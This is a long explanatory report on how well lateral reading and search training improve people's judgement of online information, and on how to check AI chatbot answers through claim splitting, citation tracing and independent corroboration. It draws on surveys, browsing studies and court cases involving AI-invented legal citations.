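*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. Some participants learned to read laterally to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and others learned to search for evidence on a specific claim. The researchers compared both groups with a control group.

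They measured *discernment*, the gap between how much a person believes true items and how much they believe false ones. Someone who believes 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones has a discernment of 30 points. If training makes this person more suspicious of everything and the figures fall to 50% and 20%, their discernment is still 30 points, so general distrust doesn't count as better judgment.

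In the German trial, both kinds of training improved discernment slightly, though the researchers could not rule out chance for every effect. Two weeks later, the training no longer had a measurable advantage. Discernment had risen in every group, including the control group, so the result is not evidence that people forgot what they had learned. The control group caught up, perhaps because taking the first test made people more careful or because the later items were easier.

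Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, studied 459 Swedish students, some of whom had spent about half an hour on a fact-checking workshop called News Evaluator, followed by a class discussion. In earlier research, the same workshop had an effect of about 0.65 after a few days, on a scale almost identical to *g*. Three months after the workshop, Nygren and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well students judged news, and the students did not report using digital checking tools more often.

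They could have missed small gains. Even with the 1,000 or so students they had planned for, they could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.33 or more. But they would probably have detected an effect that had stayed at 0.65.

The American courses gave students much more practice than a single workshop, which may be one reason their results look better. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, each additional 100 minutes of lateral reading instruction was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in *g*. Another reason is that the test in the college course awarded points for searching, while the test in the German trial measured belief. Both German training groups also seemed to search more than before, even though their discernment improved only slightly.

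### Consulting other sources or inspecting the text

Most of these trials compared training with no training or with ordinary lessons. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* compared five short courses with one another in an online experiment with 1,336 people. Some courses gave general warnings about misinformation or advice on correcting other people's posts. Others taught people to verify news, either mainly by looking for cues in the text, such as odd formatting, or mainly by checking outside sources, through lateral reading and searches for the origin of an image.

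All the courses improved people's knowledge of digital literacy, but this knowledge did not necessarily help them tell true news from false. People who learned to look for cues in the text became more sceptical of both true and false news. Those who learned to consult other sources believed more of the true news and less of the false.

These results make sense given what each method can find. Someone who inspects a text for warning signs mostly finds reasons to believe it less, because odd formatting is a reason for doubt but tidy formatting isn't evidence that the text is true. A search can turn up a second report of the same event, which is a reason to believe the first one more. In the German trial, too, training in searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy sources, while the lateral reading strategy mainly lowered trust in untrustworthy ones. Searching can therefore keep readers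 from rejecting good information as well as from accepting bad information.

### Why the same search yields more to an expert

The benefit of a search also depends on who does it. In *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication*, Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii (2026) asked 1,843 people to judge whether health statements were true. Participants could look things up, and the researchers estimated how much they did from indirect signs in their behaviour. People who checked more were right more often. Media professionals gained more from checking than laypeople did, but the results for medical professionals were inconsistent.

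The experiment was about health, so the medical professionals were the domain experts and the media professionals were closer to verification experts. One possible explanation is that a doctor who already knows the answer has little to gain from looking it up. Another is that medical training does not teach people how to search the open web. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. It also does not prove that checking caused the higher accuracy, since people chose how much to check and careful people may be more accurate anyway.

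Artemenko and colleagues also offered some participants money for correct answers, but the offer didn't make them check more or answer more accurately. If laypeople had known how to check and only lacked motivation, the money should have helped.

Skill probably matters so much because a successful search has several steps. The searcher has to phrase a query that brings up independent accounts, choose a good one from the results and understand what it implies. Suppose an expert gets each step right nine times in ten, and a novice six times in ten. The expert then succeeds in about 73% of searches and the novice in about 22%. If a course brings the novice up to the expert's level on the first step alone, the novice's success rate rises only to 32%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a course can change people's searching a good deal and their verdicts much less, as in the meta-analysis.

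Searches can go wrong at any of these steps. Historian K in Wineburg and McGrew's study failed at the first step when her query returned the website's own pages. In the college course, a student who searched but focused on an irrelevant detail got three points instead of four. Nygren and colleagues cite research in which people without enough background knowledge got lost when they read laterally, or ended up with "evidence" from poor sources. Such a search can leave someone more convinced of a false story than before.

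Prior education also seems to help people learn the skill. In the meta-analysis, university graduates gained the most from teaching, with an average effect of 0.78, while people whose highest qualification was a university entrance certificate gained only 0.20. The figure for graduates comes from only six measurements, so it may be unreliable. Age made no significant difference, which suggests that growing up with the web does not by itself teach people to judge what is on it.

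### From news items to AI answers

Nearly all of these trials asked people to judge websites, news stories or social media posts. Many of the skills they taught are for judging the publisher, which is little help with an AI answer. Fendt and colleagues excluded studies that dealt only with checking claims, so their average of 0.55 for lateral reading does not measure how much training would help someone check a chatbot's statements.

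Some studies in the meta-analysis come closer, because they taught people to evaluate content as well as sources. Their average effect was 0.37, compared with 0.48 for studies that focused only on sources, a difference that could be due to chance. The German trial's training in searching for specific claims and the experiment on health statements come closer still, because participants could check a statement without first finding out who had made it. Those who received the German training improved only a little, and in the health experiment the benefit depended on who was searching.

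One of the college students was judging a story on a website called Big League Politics about a child's skull found at an alleged sex-trafficking site. The student looked up the website on Wikipedia and found little except that former Breitbart employees had founded it. The student then searched for the headline and found a Snopes article that called the story false. Someone who read the same story in an AI answer could still search for the story itself.

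The finding about cues in the text probably matters more for AI answers than for news. Suppose an answer contains 18 true statements and two false ones, and a reader who has learned to be suspicious of its style rejects an extra 10% of both kinds. Across many such answers, the reader would reject nine more true statements for every additional false one caught. Looking up the statements avoids this loss, but the trained college students completed only about a quarter of their checks successfully. At that rate, they would settle about five of the 20 statements.

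## Task analysis: which expert habits carry over to an AI answer

Task analysis means breaking a job into steps and identifying what each step requires. Looking up a website's publisher, for instance, only works if the site has one. Comparing what the fact-checkers' habits require with what an AI answer provides shows which habits can stay as they are and which must be applied to something else. Only experiments can show how much the habits help.

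| Habit | What it needs on a website | What an AI answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring polish | Looks that cost little and so prove little | Even cheaper polish, so the habit carries over unchanged |
| Taking bearings | A publisher responsible for everything on the site | A developer whose reputation settles no single claim |
| Click restraint | A list of results with names and snippets | A list of claims and citations to choose from |
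| Tracing a claim | Links or names that lead to an original | Citations that may be missing, invented or wrong about their source |
| Corroboration | Sources that reached their conclusions separately | Other models and web pages that may share the same errors |

### Polish and publishers

Ignoring polish is the easiest habit to keep. Caulfield told Panke in *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets* that writing used to signal effort and care, and now it doesn't. Precise details also add polish. Illingworth (2026) remarks in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that a figure such as 27% makes a sentence feel checked. An exact number is easy to search for, but its precision is not evidence that it is correct.

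Taking bearings on an AI's developer is much less informative than taking bearings on a website's publisher, though it can still be worth a minute. Laflen's students began by finding out which version of ChatGPT they had used, what data it was trained on and how recent the data was. This could tell a student that the model had no training data on the past year, but not whether its definition of "toxins" was right.

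Even a tool's record on a single question may not predict its next answer to that question. Willison (2025) describes Caulfield's example of AI Mode, the version of Google search that replies with generated text. AI Mode usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly, but occasionally presented it as true.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Kalamazoo College's *AI Toolkit*, a guide for students, demonstrates claim splitting on a ChatGPT essay about the undergraduate years of Jim Henson, the creator of the Muppets, at Ohio State University. Henson actually studied at the University of Maryland. Two short paragraphs of the essay contain at least four claims:

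- Henson studied at Ohio State.
- He took part in puppetry on campus as a student.
- A professor named Richard Lederer taught drama there.
- Lederer encouraged Henson's interest in puppets.

A reader should check the university first, because the other claims depend on it and any biography of Henson settles it. Henson did do puppetry as a student, but at a different university, so a reader who searched only for his student puppetry could find apparent support for a false sentence. The toolkit reports a quick search that found no Richard Lederer at either university, only a writer on language with no apparent connection to Henson.

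The wrong university came from the prompt, and the toolkit warns that AI will not spot a user's incorrect assumptions. That warning is now too strong, since in some of Caulfield's examples the AI corrects a false story without being asked. But readers should still put their own assumptions on the list of claims to check.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide an error in the reasoning. Caulfield told Panke that most misinformation consists of facts that are correct on their own but presented as evidence of something they cannot show. Suppose an AI correctly writes that a town installed speed cameras in 2023 and that accidents fell in 2024, then credits the cameras. Both facts would pass a check, so the checker also needs to list the claim that the cameras caused the fall.

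### Choosing which claims to open

Few readers will check every claim in a long answer, so click restraint applies to claims as well as links. Which claims to check depends mainly on what would happen if they were false.

Professional fact-checkers already choose claims this way. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) describes a method for forecasting the harm that false claims could do, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. By the same reasoning, someone reading an AI answer about a medicine should check the dose before checking the year regulators approved the drug. A claim also deserves priority if much of the answer depends on it, as with the claim about Henson's university.

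*The CARE approach for academic librarians* (Lo, 2025) suggests checking one or two central claims against trusted sources. This is a good habit, but a weak test of the whole answer. If two of 20 claims are false and a reader checks two at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is only 19%. A reader who finds that both are true still knows little about the other 18, so it makes more sense to check the claims they intend to use.

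The first few links are not a reliable sample either. When Caulfield tested a long fact-checking prompt on Google's Gemini 2.5, the invented links began around the tenth or eleventh. He told Panke that he would have recommended Gemini if he had clicked only the first few.

### Three questions about a citation

For each citation, readers need to ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it deserves trust.

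A search for the exact title usually shows whether a source exists. Kalamazoo College warns that an AI answer may credit an invented article to a real person, so finding the author is not enough. Illingworth reports that invented references have almost stopped appearing in his own use of AI.

He now more often finds that a real source doesn't support everything in the summary. For example, the summary may present a correlation as a cause or a limitation as a key finding. He cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced summaries that generalised more broadly than the originals. In one part of the study, AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, although the Claude models stayed close to the originals.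 The models tested are at least a year old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

One reason for such mismatches may be the way AI systems handle sources. A careful scholar reads a source before writing the sentence that cites it. On the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed, Caulfield said that keeping track of where information came from is "a bolt on afterthought" for AI. Readers therefore can't assume that a sentence came from the document linked beside it.

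The first link may also lead to somebody else's account of the source. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class exercise in which students investigate a claim that eating chocolate improves memory. The AI answer links to Study Finds, a site that reports on research, which links to the journal article. The highlights at the top of the journal article mention flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but do not mention chocolate. The students have to follow two links to see what the researchers tested.

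Once a source has passed these checks, the fact-checkers' original habits apply in full. Even if a chatbot summarises a report from minimumwage.com perfectly, the reader still needs to know that a public relations firm was behind the site.

People seem to neglect evaluating sources when they use AI. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, watched 30 adults research questions about health and science with Google and with Bing-Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. On Google, 23 of them opened official sources such as health ministry pages or academic articles, even when these weren't at the top of the results. With Bing-Chat, half clicked on the cited links to check whether the summary matched the source, but none did so to evaluate the source itself. The sessions took place in 2023, when chatbots were new to most people, so habits may have changed.

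### Why corroboration needs independence

Suppose two people each get 10% of true-or-false questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the questions. But if they learned the subject from the same flawed textbook, they will often be wrong on the same questions.

A correlation measures how closely their errors go together. At 0, one person's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and at 1 the two always make errors on the same questions. At 0.5, the share of questions that both get wrong is:

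0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%

The first part, 0.1 × 0.1, is the 1% overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared errors. This extra overlap means a reader should be much less confident when the two agree. Agreement lowers the original 10% risk of error to about 1.2% if their errors are independent, but only to about 6% if the correlation is 0.5.

Two AI models can share errors because they learned from similar data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This shows that errors overlap, although the figure is not a correlation of the kind in the example above.

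More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because some official answers were wrong, so good models were marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But if the pattern is real, better models will make fewer mistakes but won't be much better at catching each other's.

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested eight models from four families on 6,000 questions. When a model was wrong, a fresh answer from the same model repeated the error 41–77% of the time, depending on the type of question. A model from another family gave the same wrong answer 19–44% of the time. On one set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models' first answers were wrong 19.5% of the time on average. Chejarla's averages imply that answers repeated by the same model were still wrong about 16% of the time, and answers matched by a model from another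 family about 11% of the time. Asking a model from another family is therefore a better check than asking the same model twice, but agreement still leaves a good deal of risk.

Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. When a reworked prompt and a model from another family both produced the same alternative answer, the first answer was wrong 79% of the time. A reader who gets conflicting answers therefore has a strong reason to check a source.

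Consulting more models does not necessarily make the answer more reliable. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models, which was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

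*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to voting. It reports that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct answers better than a model trained to grade each reasoning step. But it also finds that whether this works depends on the models making different errors, so the two papers are compatible. All of these results concern models answering test questions, not whether people catch more errors by asking a second AI.

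Different web pages can contain the same error too. Ten articles based on one press release count as one source. AI makes such copying easier because, as Caulfield told Panke, anyone can now generate and share five pages of text that no human has checked. If a chatbot invents a date and somebody posts the answer online, the next person to search for that date may find the post and take it as confirmation.

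Readers should therefore count the original sources of a claim rather than the pages that repeat it. A page's age can also help, because a page archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is unlikely to contain chatbot text.

### The 27% that was not in the paper

In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper. According to the summary, the paper dated from 2019 and proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth knew both statements were false because he had written the paper, but a reader who had never heard of it would have had to check.

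Judging the summary by its writing would not have helped, because it had the confident tone of an abstract. Looking up Claude, which Illingworth describes as the top model of the time, would not have helped either.

Claim splitting gives the reader separate claims to check. The summary implies that the paper exists, that it appeared in 2019, that the researchers measured memory, that memory improved by 27% and that poetry caused the improvement. The word "proved" adds a claim about how strong the evidence is. The 27% is the best claim to check first, because a reader is most likely to repeat it and it can't be right unless the researchers measured memory.

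The paper does exist. A search for its title, *Rhyme and reason*, would lead to an article that Illingworth and Kirsten Jack published in *Climate Risk Management* in 2018. The wrong year is a small warning sign, but a reader checking only for invented references would stop here.

The reader needs access to the article to discover the error, but no expertise in poetry or climate change. A search for "27%" finds nothing, because Illingworth and Jack did not study memory. They ran poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees. They then analysed the poems to understand what the participants knew and thought about environmental change.

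Checking the source's reputation first would have been misleading. The researchers and the journal are real, so a reader who used lateral reading only to judge the publisher would have found good reasons to trust the paper. But the false finding isn't in the paper, so the paper's reputation doesn't support it.

Looking for corroboration could have misled a reader in a similar way. A reader who searched for "poetry improves memory" might have found other research that agreed and concluded that the summary was right. That research could support the general idea, but not the claim that this paper had found a 27% improvement. When an answer credits a finding to a particular source, readers should open that source before looking for agreement elsewhere.

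Illingworth now uses a prompt that asks the AI for the title, author, year and link of the source for every factual statement, and for the exact sentence that supports it. The prompt also asks whether the answer has presented a correlation as a cause. He warns that the AI can invent both the source and the quoted sentence, so readers still have to open the source, which he says takes about two minutes.

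### Leaving the chatbot or searching with it

Kalamazoo College advises students to leave the AI answer, open a new tab and look for outside support for each claim on their list. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* likewise offers teachers a 60-minute Stanford lesson that presents lateral reading as a way to check AI answers. In Caulfield's method, the reader stays in the chatbot longer. He told Panke that he had dismissed ChatGPT as "junk" for verification in 2022, but changed his mind when chatbots gained the ability to search the web.

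Caulfield (2026), in *New AI Information Literacy Videos Released (starring, in part, me)*, calls his method "Get It In, Track It Down, Follow Up". The user pastes the whole item into the AI without asking anything, clicks through to the sources, and then asks a follow-up question about the evidence.

Caulfield's example is a social media post about the discovery of insulin, in which scientists walk along a ward injecting comatose children and the first child wakes before they reach the last bed. He gave AI Mode a screenshot of the post and no question. According to the answer, insulin did save a 14-year-old boy in Toronto in 1922, but the story about the ward was heavily dramatised and the photograph in the post was an unrelated picture from around 1915. Someone who asked only whether the children woke so quickly might never have thought to question the photograph.

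A reader still has to trace the answer's claims to their original sources. The answer credits the photograph's details to Library and Archives Canada, but the link leads to ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers. One of the citations for the boy's treatment is an Instagram post. Both may be accurate, but a reader who wanted to publish the correction would need to find the archive's own record.

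In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield recommends a follow-up that asks for evidence on both sides. He pasted in a post that blamed the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues, and the first answer largely restated the post's argument. He then asked what evidence there was for and against Bowlero being bad for league play. The second answer included the company's side, with a claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling could bring in about $60,000, compared with about $50,000 from a league over 36 weeks.

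Caulfield says that in more than a thousand tests, almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers. He scored the answers with a program he had built, while working with Google on a training curriculum, so independent tests would make the result more convincing.

Both approaches eventually send readers to sources outside the AI. *Mike Caulfield in The Atlantic* quotes Caulfield as wanting chatbots to be a conduit for information and not "an arbiter of truth". The approaches differ mainly on when a reader can stop. The Kalamazoo toolkit tells students to repeat the check for each claim, whereas Caulfield thinks a curious reader can stop after the follow-up. He would trace the $60,000 figure if he planned to share it, if something important depended on it or if it provoked a strong emotion. He noticed that many of the answer's citations led to Reddit, where the figure might have come from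 an anonymous user.

Each approach catches errors that the other can miss. A reader who leaves immediately searches only for the claims in the answer, and may not notice what it omits. If the reader stays, the check isn't independent of the answer, because the AI selected the sources for both. Common Sense combines the two approaches in a 45-minute lesson, in which students use AI to find sources and counterevidence and then confirm its output against the original source. For an important claim, readers would also do well to run at least one search themselves, to find a source that the AI didn't choose.

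### Which answers a source can settle

All these methods work best on claims that a source could confirm or refute, but people also ask AI for explanations, drafts and plans. Lo, a university librarian, classifies AI answers as factual, interpretive, constructive or strategic. A single answer can contain more than one kind.

A reader can check a factual answer, such as the date of the Meiji Restoration, against an encyclopedia. The false claim about poetry and memory was also factual, so opening one article could settle it.

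An interpretive answer explains or compares, for instance by giving reasons for the fall of the Roman Empire. Sources can confirm the dates and events, but they can't show that there is only one reasonable way to weigh the causes. Lo suggests asking whose perspective the answer reflects and which causes are missing. Reading two historians who disagree would help more than finding a second page that agrees with the AI.

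Constructive answers, such as a paragraph introducing climate justice or Gemini's paper against stairs, supply material for a piece of writing. Readers can check the facts and references in a draft, but they can't look up whether it suits their purpose or expresses what they think.

Strategic answers recommend what to do, such as how to study for an exam. A student can check the exam date and the university's rules, but whether the plan is good depends on how much time the student has and what they already know.

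Many practical questions call for more than one kind of checking. Lo (2026), in *How to know if you can trust an AI's answer*, describes asking Google whether to take a daily aspirin. The AI answer included medical information, a warning about risks and an offer of more tailored guidance if Lo provided their age and medical history. A good medical reference can confirm the general risks of aspirin, but a doctor who knows Lo's history is needed to judge whether Lo should take it.

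## Surveys and field observation: how people check AI answers in practice

To learn what people do with AI answers when nobody has told them to check, researchers have watched them work, asked about their habits and recorded what they click. Court files also contain cases in which lawyers skipped a check that their profession requires.

### Sixteen researchers and their chatbots

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers (11 PhD students and five postdocs) in fields such as law, finance, psychology and games studies. Each spent 30 minutes on a task they had already planned to do with a chatbot, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. They thought aloud over Zoom, which recorded their screens, and then answered questions for about 15 minutes. The observers did not mention their interest in checking until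 afterwards, so that participants would not check more than usual.

Researchers often began checking when something in the answer clashed with what they already knew. One PhD student noticed that ChatGPT had merged two items from a list in a paper, and went back to the paper. Others became suspicious when a summary didn't use the paper's own terms, or when a bold statement had no reference.

This trigger often fails to prompt checking by the people who most need to check. Researchers who knew a paper checked parts of its summary, while those who were new to a paper often accepted the summary without checking. One participant said they had never heard of a method and called it "I guess, useful", but also said that unfamiliar topics need more rigorous evaluation.

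Checking also depended on what the answer was for. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other research. This spares them from checking material they never use, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people who wait may never check. They also cite research showing that information people first accepted as true can continue to influence their reasoning.

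Six participants noticed mistakes and left them uncorrected. One saw that ChatGPT had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4v", but decided the difference didn't matter. That participant did check where the paper's data came from, because understanding the data was the purpose of the task.

One successful check could also lead people to stop checking. A data scientist looked up a quotation that ChatGPT had supplied and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. They judged the quotation correct and did not look up the next two. But ChatGPT had joined two sentences into one, which would be a misquotation in a published paper.

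### Which strategies worked

Visani Scozzi and colleagues did not mark the chatbots' answers right or wrong, so a strategy "worked" if the researcher learned what they wanted to know from it.

| Strategy | Type | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same chatbot for sources or more detail | Vertical, until the user opens a source | One researcher learned whether a paper mentioned a particular impairment | Three requests on a novel topic produced invented references and the same two links |
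| Comparing the answer with the prompt | Vertical | Showed that an answer had drifted from the impairment in the prompt to blindness | Slow, because the opening paragraph echoed the prompt |
| Searching for a cited paper elsewhere | Lateral | Exposed an invented reference | Shows that a paper exists, but not what it says |
| Looking up an author's record | Lateral | A directory of publications showed the author's work and affiliations | Does not settle any single claim |
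| Opening the source to find the claim | Lateral | A text search found the idea once the researcher shortened the phrase | Text searches failed when the chatbot had reworded the source |
| Asking another AI tool | Lateral, but perhaps not independent | A second tool summarised the original paper | Two chatbots can agree because they share an error |

The search for the invented reference worked as a check because it showed that the reference was bad, although Visani Scozzi and colleagues count it as a failure because the researcher never found the paper. Asking whether a paper mentioned an impairment was a less convincing success, because the answer came from the same chatbot that had written the original summary.

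Checking outside the chatbot didn't always help either. One postdoc was using a version of ChatGPT linked to Consensus, a search tool for academic papers. They distrusted the chatbot, so they opened a paper's page on Consensus, which wrongly labelled the paper a systematic review. They believed the label and discarded the paper because they didn't want systematic reviews. The same postdoc rejected another paper because its journal, *Japanese Psychological Research*, didn't sound highly ranked. They made this vertical judgement from the name, although looking the journal up would have been easy.

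A finance student asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula and recalculated its values in a programming environment. This check was neither vertical nor lateral, and for arithmetic it is better than finding a second page that agrees.

Most participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, so invented references may now be rarer than in these sessions. The study also relied on participants thinking aloud, and they didn't voice most of their quick decisions not to check, so the sessions can't show what share of claims they left unchecked.

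### What people say they do

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online in December 2024 and January 2025, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who had used a chatbot, 38% said they always verify the information they receive, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% never.

Many of the selective checkers had sensible rules for when to check. One person was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, or when the answer seemed less logical. Another checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear, which is riskier because a false statement in fluent prose may seem clear and correct.

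The 38% figure probably overstates how many people always check. Most people know that they ought to check, and they remember the times they did more easily than the times it didn't occur to them. "Verify" is also vague, and someone who rereads an answer sceptically may count that as verifying it. Ryser and colleagues found that some people who said they always verify also admitted to relying on AI summaries uncritically.

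The survey itself may have made people more cautious, because it included an example of an invented answer. Two respondents seem to have lost trust in ChatGPT after seeing the example, and one of them then recalled having used ChatGPT to summarise many texts. Ryser and colleagues also recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, which may have brought in people more used to checking sources than the average user.

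Other surveys suggest that people check less. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. These results may be consistent with the 89% who say they check always or sometimes, since the same employee may check a figure for a client but accept a meeting summary unchecked.

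### What people click

Browsing records avoid errors caused by memory and wishful thinking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults who let an app track it throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

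About 520 of the 900 people saw at least one summary that month, averaging roughly 24 each. At a rate of 1%, the average person in this group would open a source cited in a summary about once every four months.

Google objected that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. One weakness is that Pew ran the searches again in April to see which produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page in March. Pew also recorded only the first three sources in each summary. Because long searches and questions produce summaries more often, the gap between 8% and 15% may partly reflect what people searched for.

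These weaknesses matter less for the 1% figure, which would still be small if the true rate were several times higher. However, it can't be compared directly with the 38% who say they always check, because it is a share of visits rather than people, and the survey was about ChatGPT, not Google. Many searches are too trivial to need a check, and somebody who doubts a summary may run a new search instead of clicking on its links, which Pew would have counted as continuing to search. But in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, people ended their browsing session straight afterwards, so they did no further checking in that session.

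People seem to open more sources when researchers are watching or the task is demanding. Half of the adults in the study by Dabran-Zivan and colleagues clicked links that Bing-Chat cited, but an observer was with them, while most of Pew's participants were presumably going about their usual activities.

Some people also use citations without opening them. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes Northwestern University researchers' interviews with 20 people who get news from AI. The interviewees reported scanning the citations for outlets such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. One reasoned that they could trust CNN, so they could trust what the AI told them.

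This resembles click restraint, except that fact-checkers then open a result. Readers have to open the linked page to check whether CNN reported the claim in the AI answer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found in tests that chatbots misattributed quotations and invented links.

### When an answer looks complete

Readers can find an AI answer thorough even when it cites no sources. In a pilot study by the Digital Inquiry Group, which grew out of the Stanford research on fact-checkers, students used AI to search the internet and evaluated a ChatGPT answer that had no citations. Wineburg and Ziv report that one student said, "It touches on everything you could think of to ask," and another wrote that the response was detailed.

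Both comments are vertical judgements, much like the student's remark about bullet points on the pediatricians' website. Wineburg and Ziv do not say how many students took part or how many responded this way, so the comments don't show how common the mistake is. The group is now testing lessons that teach students to ask a chatbot for its sources. The 16 researchers' experience suggests that these lessons should also teach students to open those sources, because a chatbot that is asked repeatedly for references can invent them.

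Legal advice carries higher stakes, and people who can't afford a lawyer may have nobody to ask. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for their own legal matters, such as a debt, a divorce or a dispute with a landlord.

About 17% of the posts mentioned an independent check, such as consulting another AI model, an authoritative legal source or a professional. Fifteen posts, which were 10% of the total and more than half of those mentioning an independent check, described comparing several models. One person spoke of making the models "argue with each other". Comparing models is one of the weaker checks when the models share errors.

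In 30 cases, or 20%, people took the AI's advice to a forum while the replies could still affect what they did. This is a lateral check, and its value depends on who replies. In the legal forums, 66% of replies discussed the substance of the case, compared with 11% in the forums about AI tools. But about 95% of all replies were in the AI forums, and a third of those were off topic.

Most posts mentioned neither kind of check. Owens and colleagues conclude that people acted on advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. Some checks probably went unmentioned, so 17% is a minimum for these posts. The 20% may be too high for everyone who uses AI for legal advice, because the study covers only people who post on Reddit, and people often post there to ask strangers for their opinion.

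Checking could have caught the AI errors described in two posts. In one, a person nearly failed to notify a defendant of a lawsuit after relying on a court address that the AI had invented. In the other, a lawyer reported that GPT-4 had made up nine of the ten case citations in a motion.

### Lawyers who did not look up their cases

Lawyers can check whether a court decision exists by typing its name and reference number into a legal database, so they have less excuse than laypeople for citing one that doesn't. Yet Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that, by November 2026, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 court cases, from more than 40 countries, that involved invented or suspect AI content.

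In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a family sued Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes in federal court in Wyoming. In January 2025 the family's lawyers filed a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyers admitted in *Plaintiffs’ Response to Court’s Order to Show Cause* that the cases "were not legitimate" and traced them to their firm's own AI platform. The firm, Morgan & Morgan, was the 42nd largest in the United States by number of lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *No. 42 law firm by head count sanctioned over fake case citations*.

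The motion carried three lawyers' electronic signatures. One lawyer had drafted it and relied on the AI for the citations. The other two neither drafted nor reviewed it, according to *Office of Bar Counsel*, an account of the case for lawyers. None of the three had looked up the cases, though a reader could reasonably have assumed that all of them vouched for each citation. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each, according to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

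Such fines have not ended the problem. In February 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wyoming, fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 for a brief that cited several nonexistent cases, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). In September the court proposed a rule that would require anyone filing a document prepared with generative AI to certify that a human had verified the cited authorities, quotations and legal analysis.

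The Tenth Circuit's clerk told Reuters that lawyers already had a duty to check their filings but that some were still failing to check AI material, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers argued that the existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit published its new rules on November 20, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page.

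Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the adopted rule covers cited authorities and quotations. If a party breaks it, the court can strike the document, treat the affected argument as waived or dismiss the appeal. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state courts now require a similar check. Signing a certificate may remind a lawyer to look up the cases, but the lawyers in *Wadsworth* had also signed their motion.

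Court records show that trained people sometimes skip an easy check, but not how often. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and check properly, and the database contains only cases where somebody noticed a problem. Courts may also catch more errors than other workplaces, because the opposing side has a reason to look for them. According to Henderson, Charlotin found that cases with invented citations have become less frequent this year and attributes the decline to greater awareness and better AI models. Because better models could explain the decline, it doesn't prove that lawyers are checking more.

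### Whether checking makes people more accurate

None of these studies compared the accuracy of people who checked a lot with that of people who checked little. Such a comparison could have made checking look more or less useful than it is.

Checking could look more useful than it is, because the researchers who knew a subject were quicker to notice that something was off, which led them to check, and they would probably have made fewer mistakes than a newcomer even without checking. The same doubt applies to the health experiment by Artemenko and colleagues.

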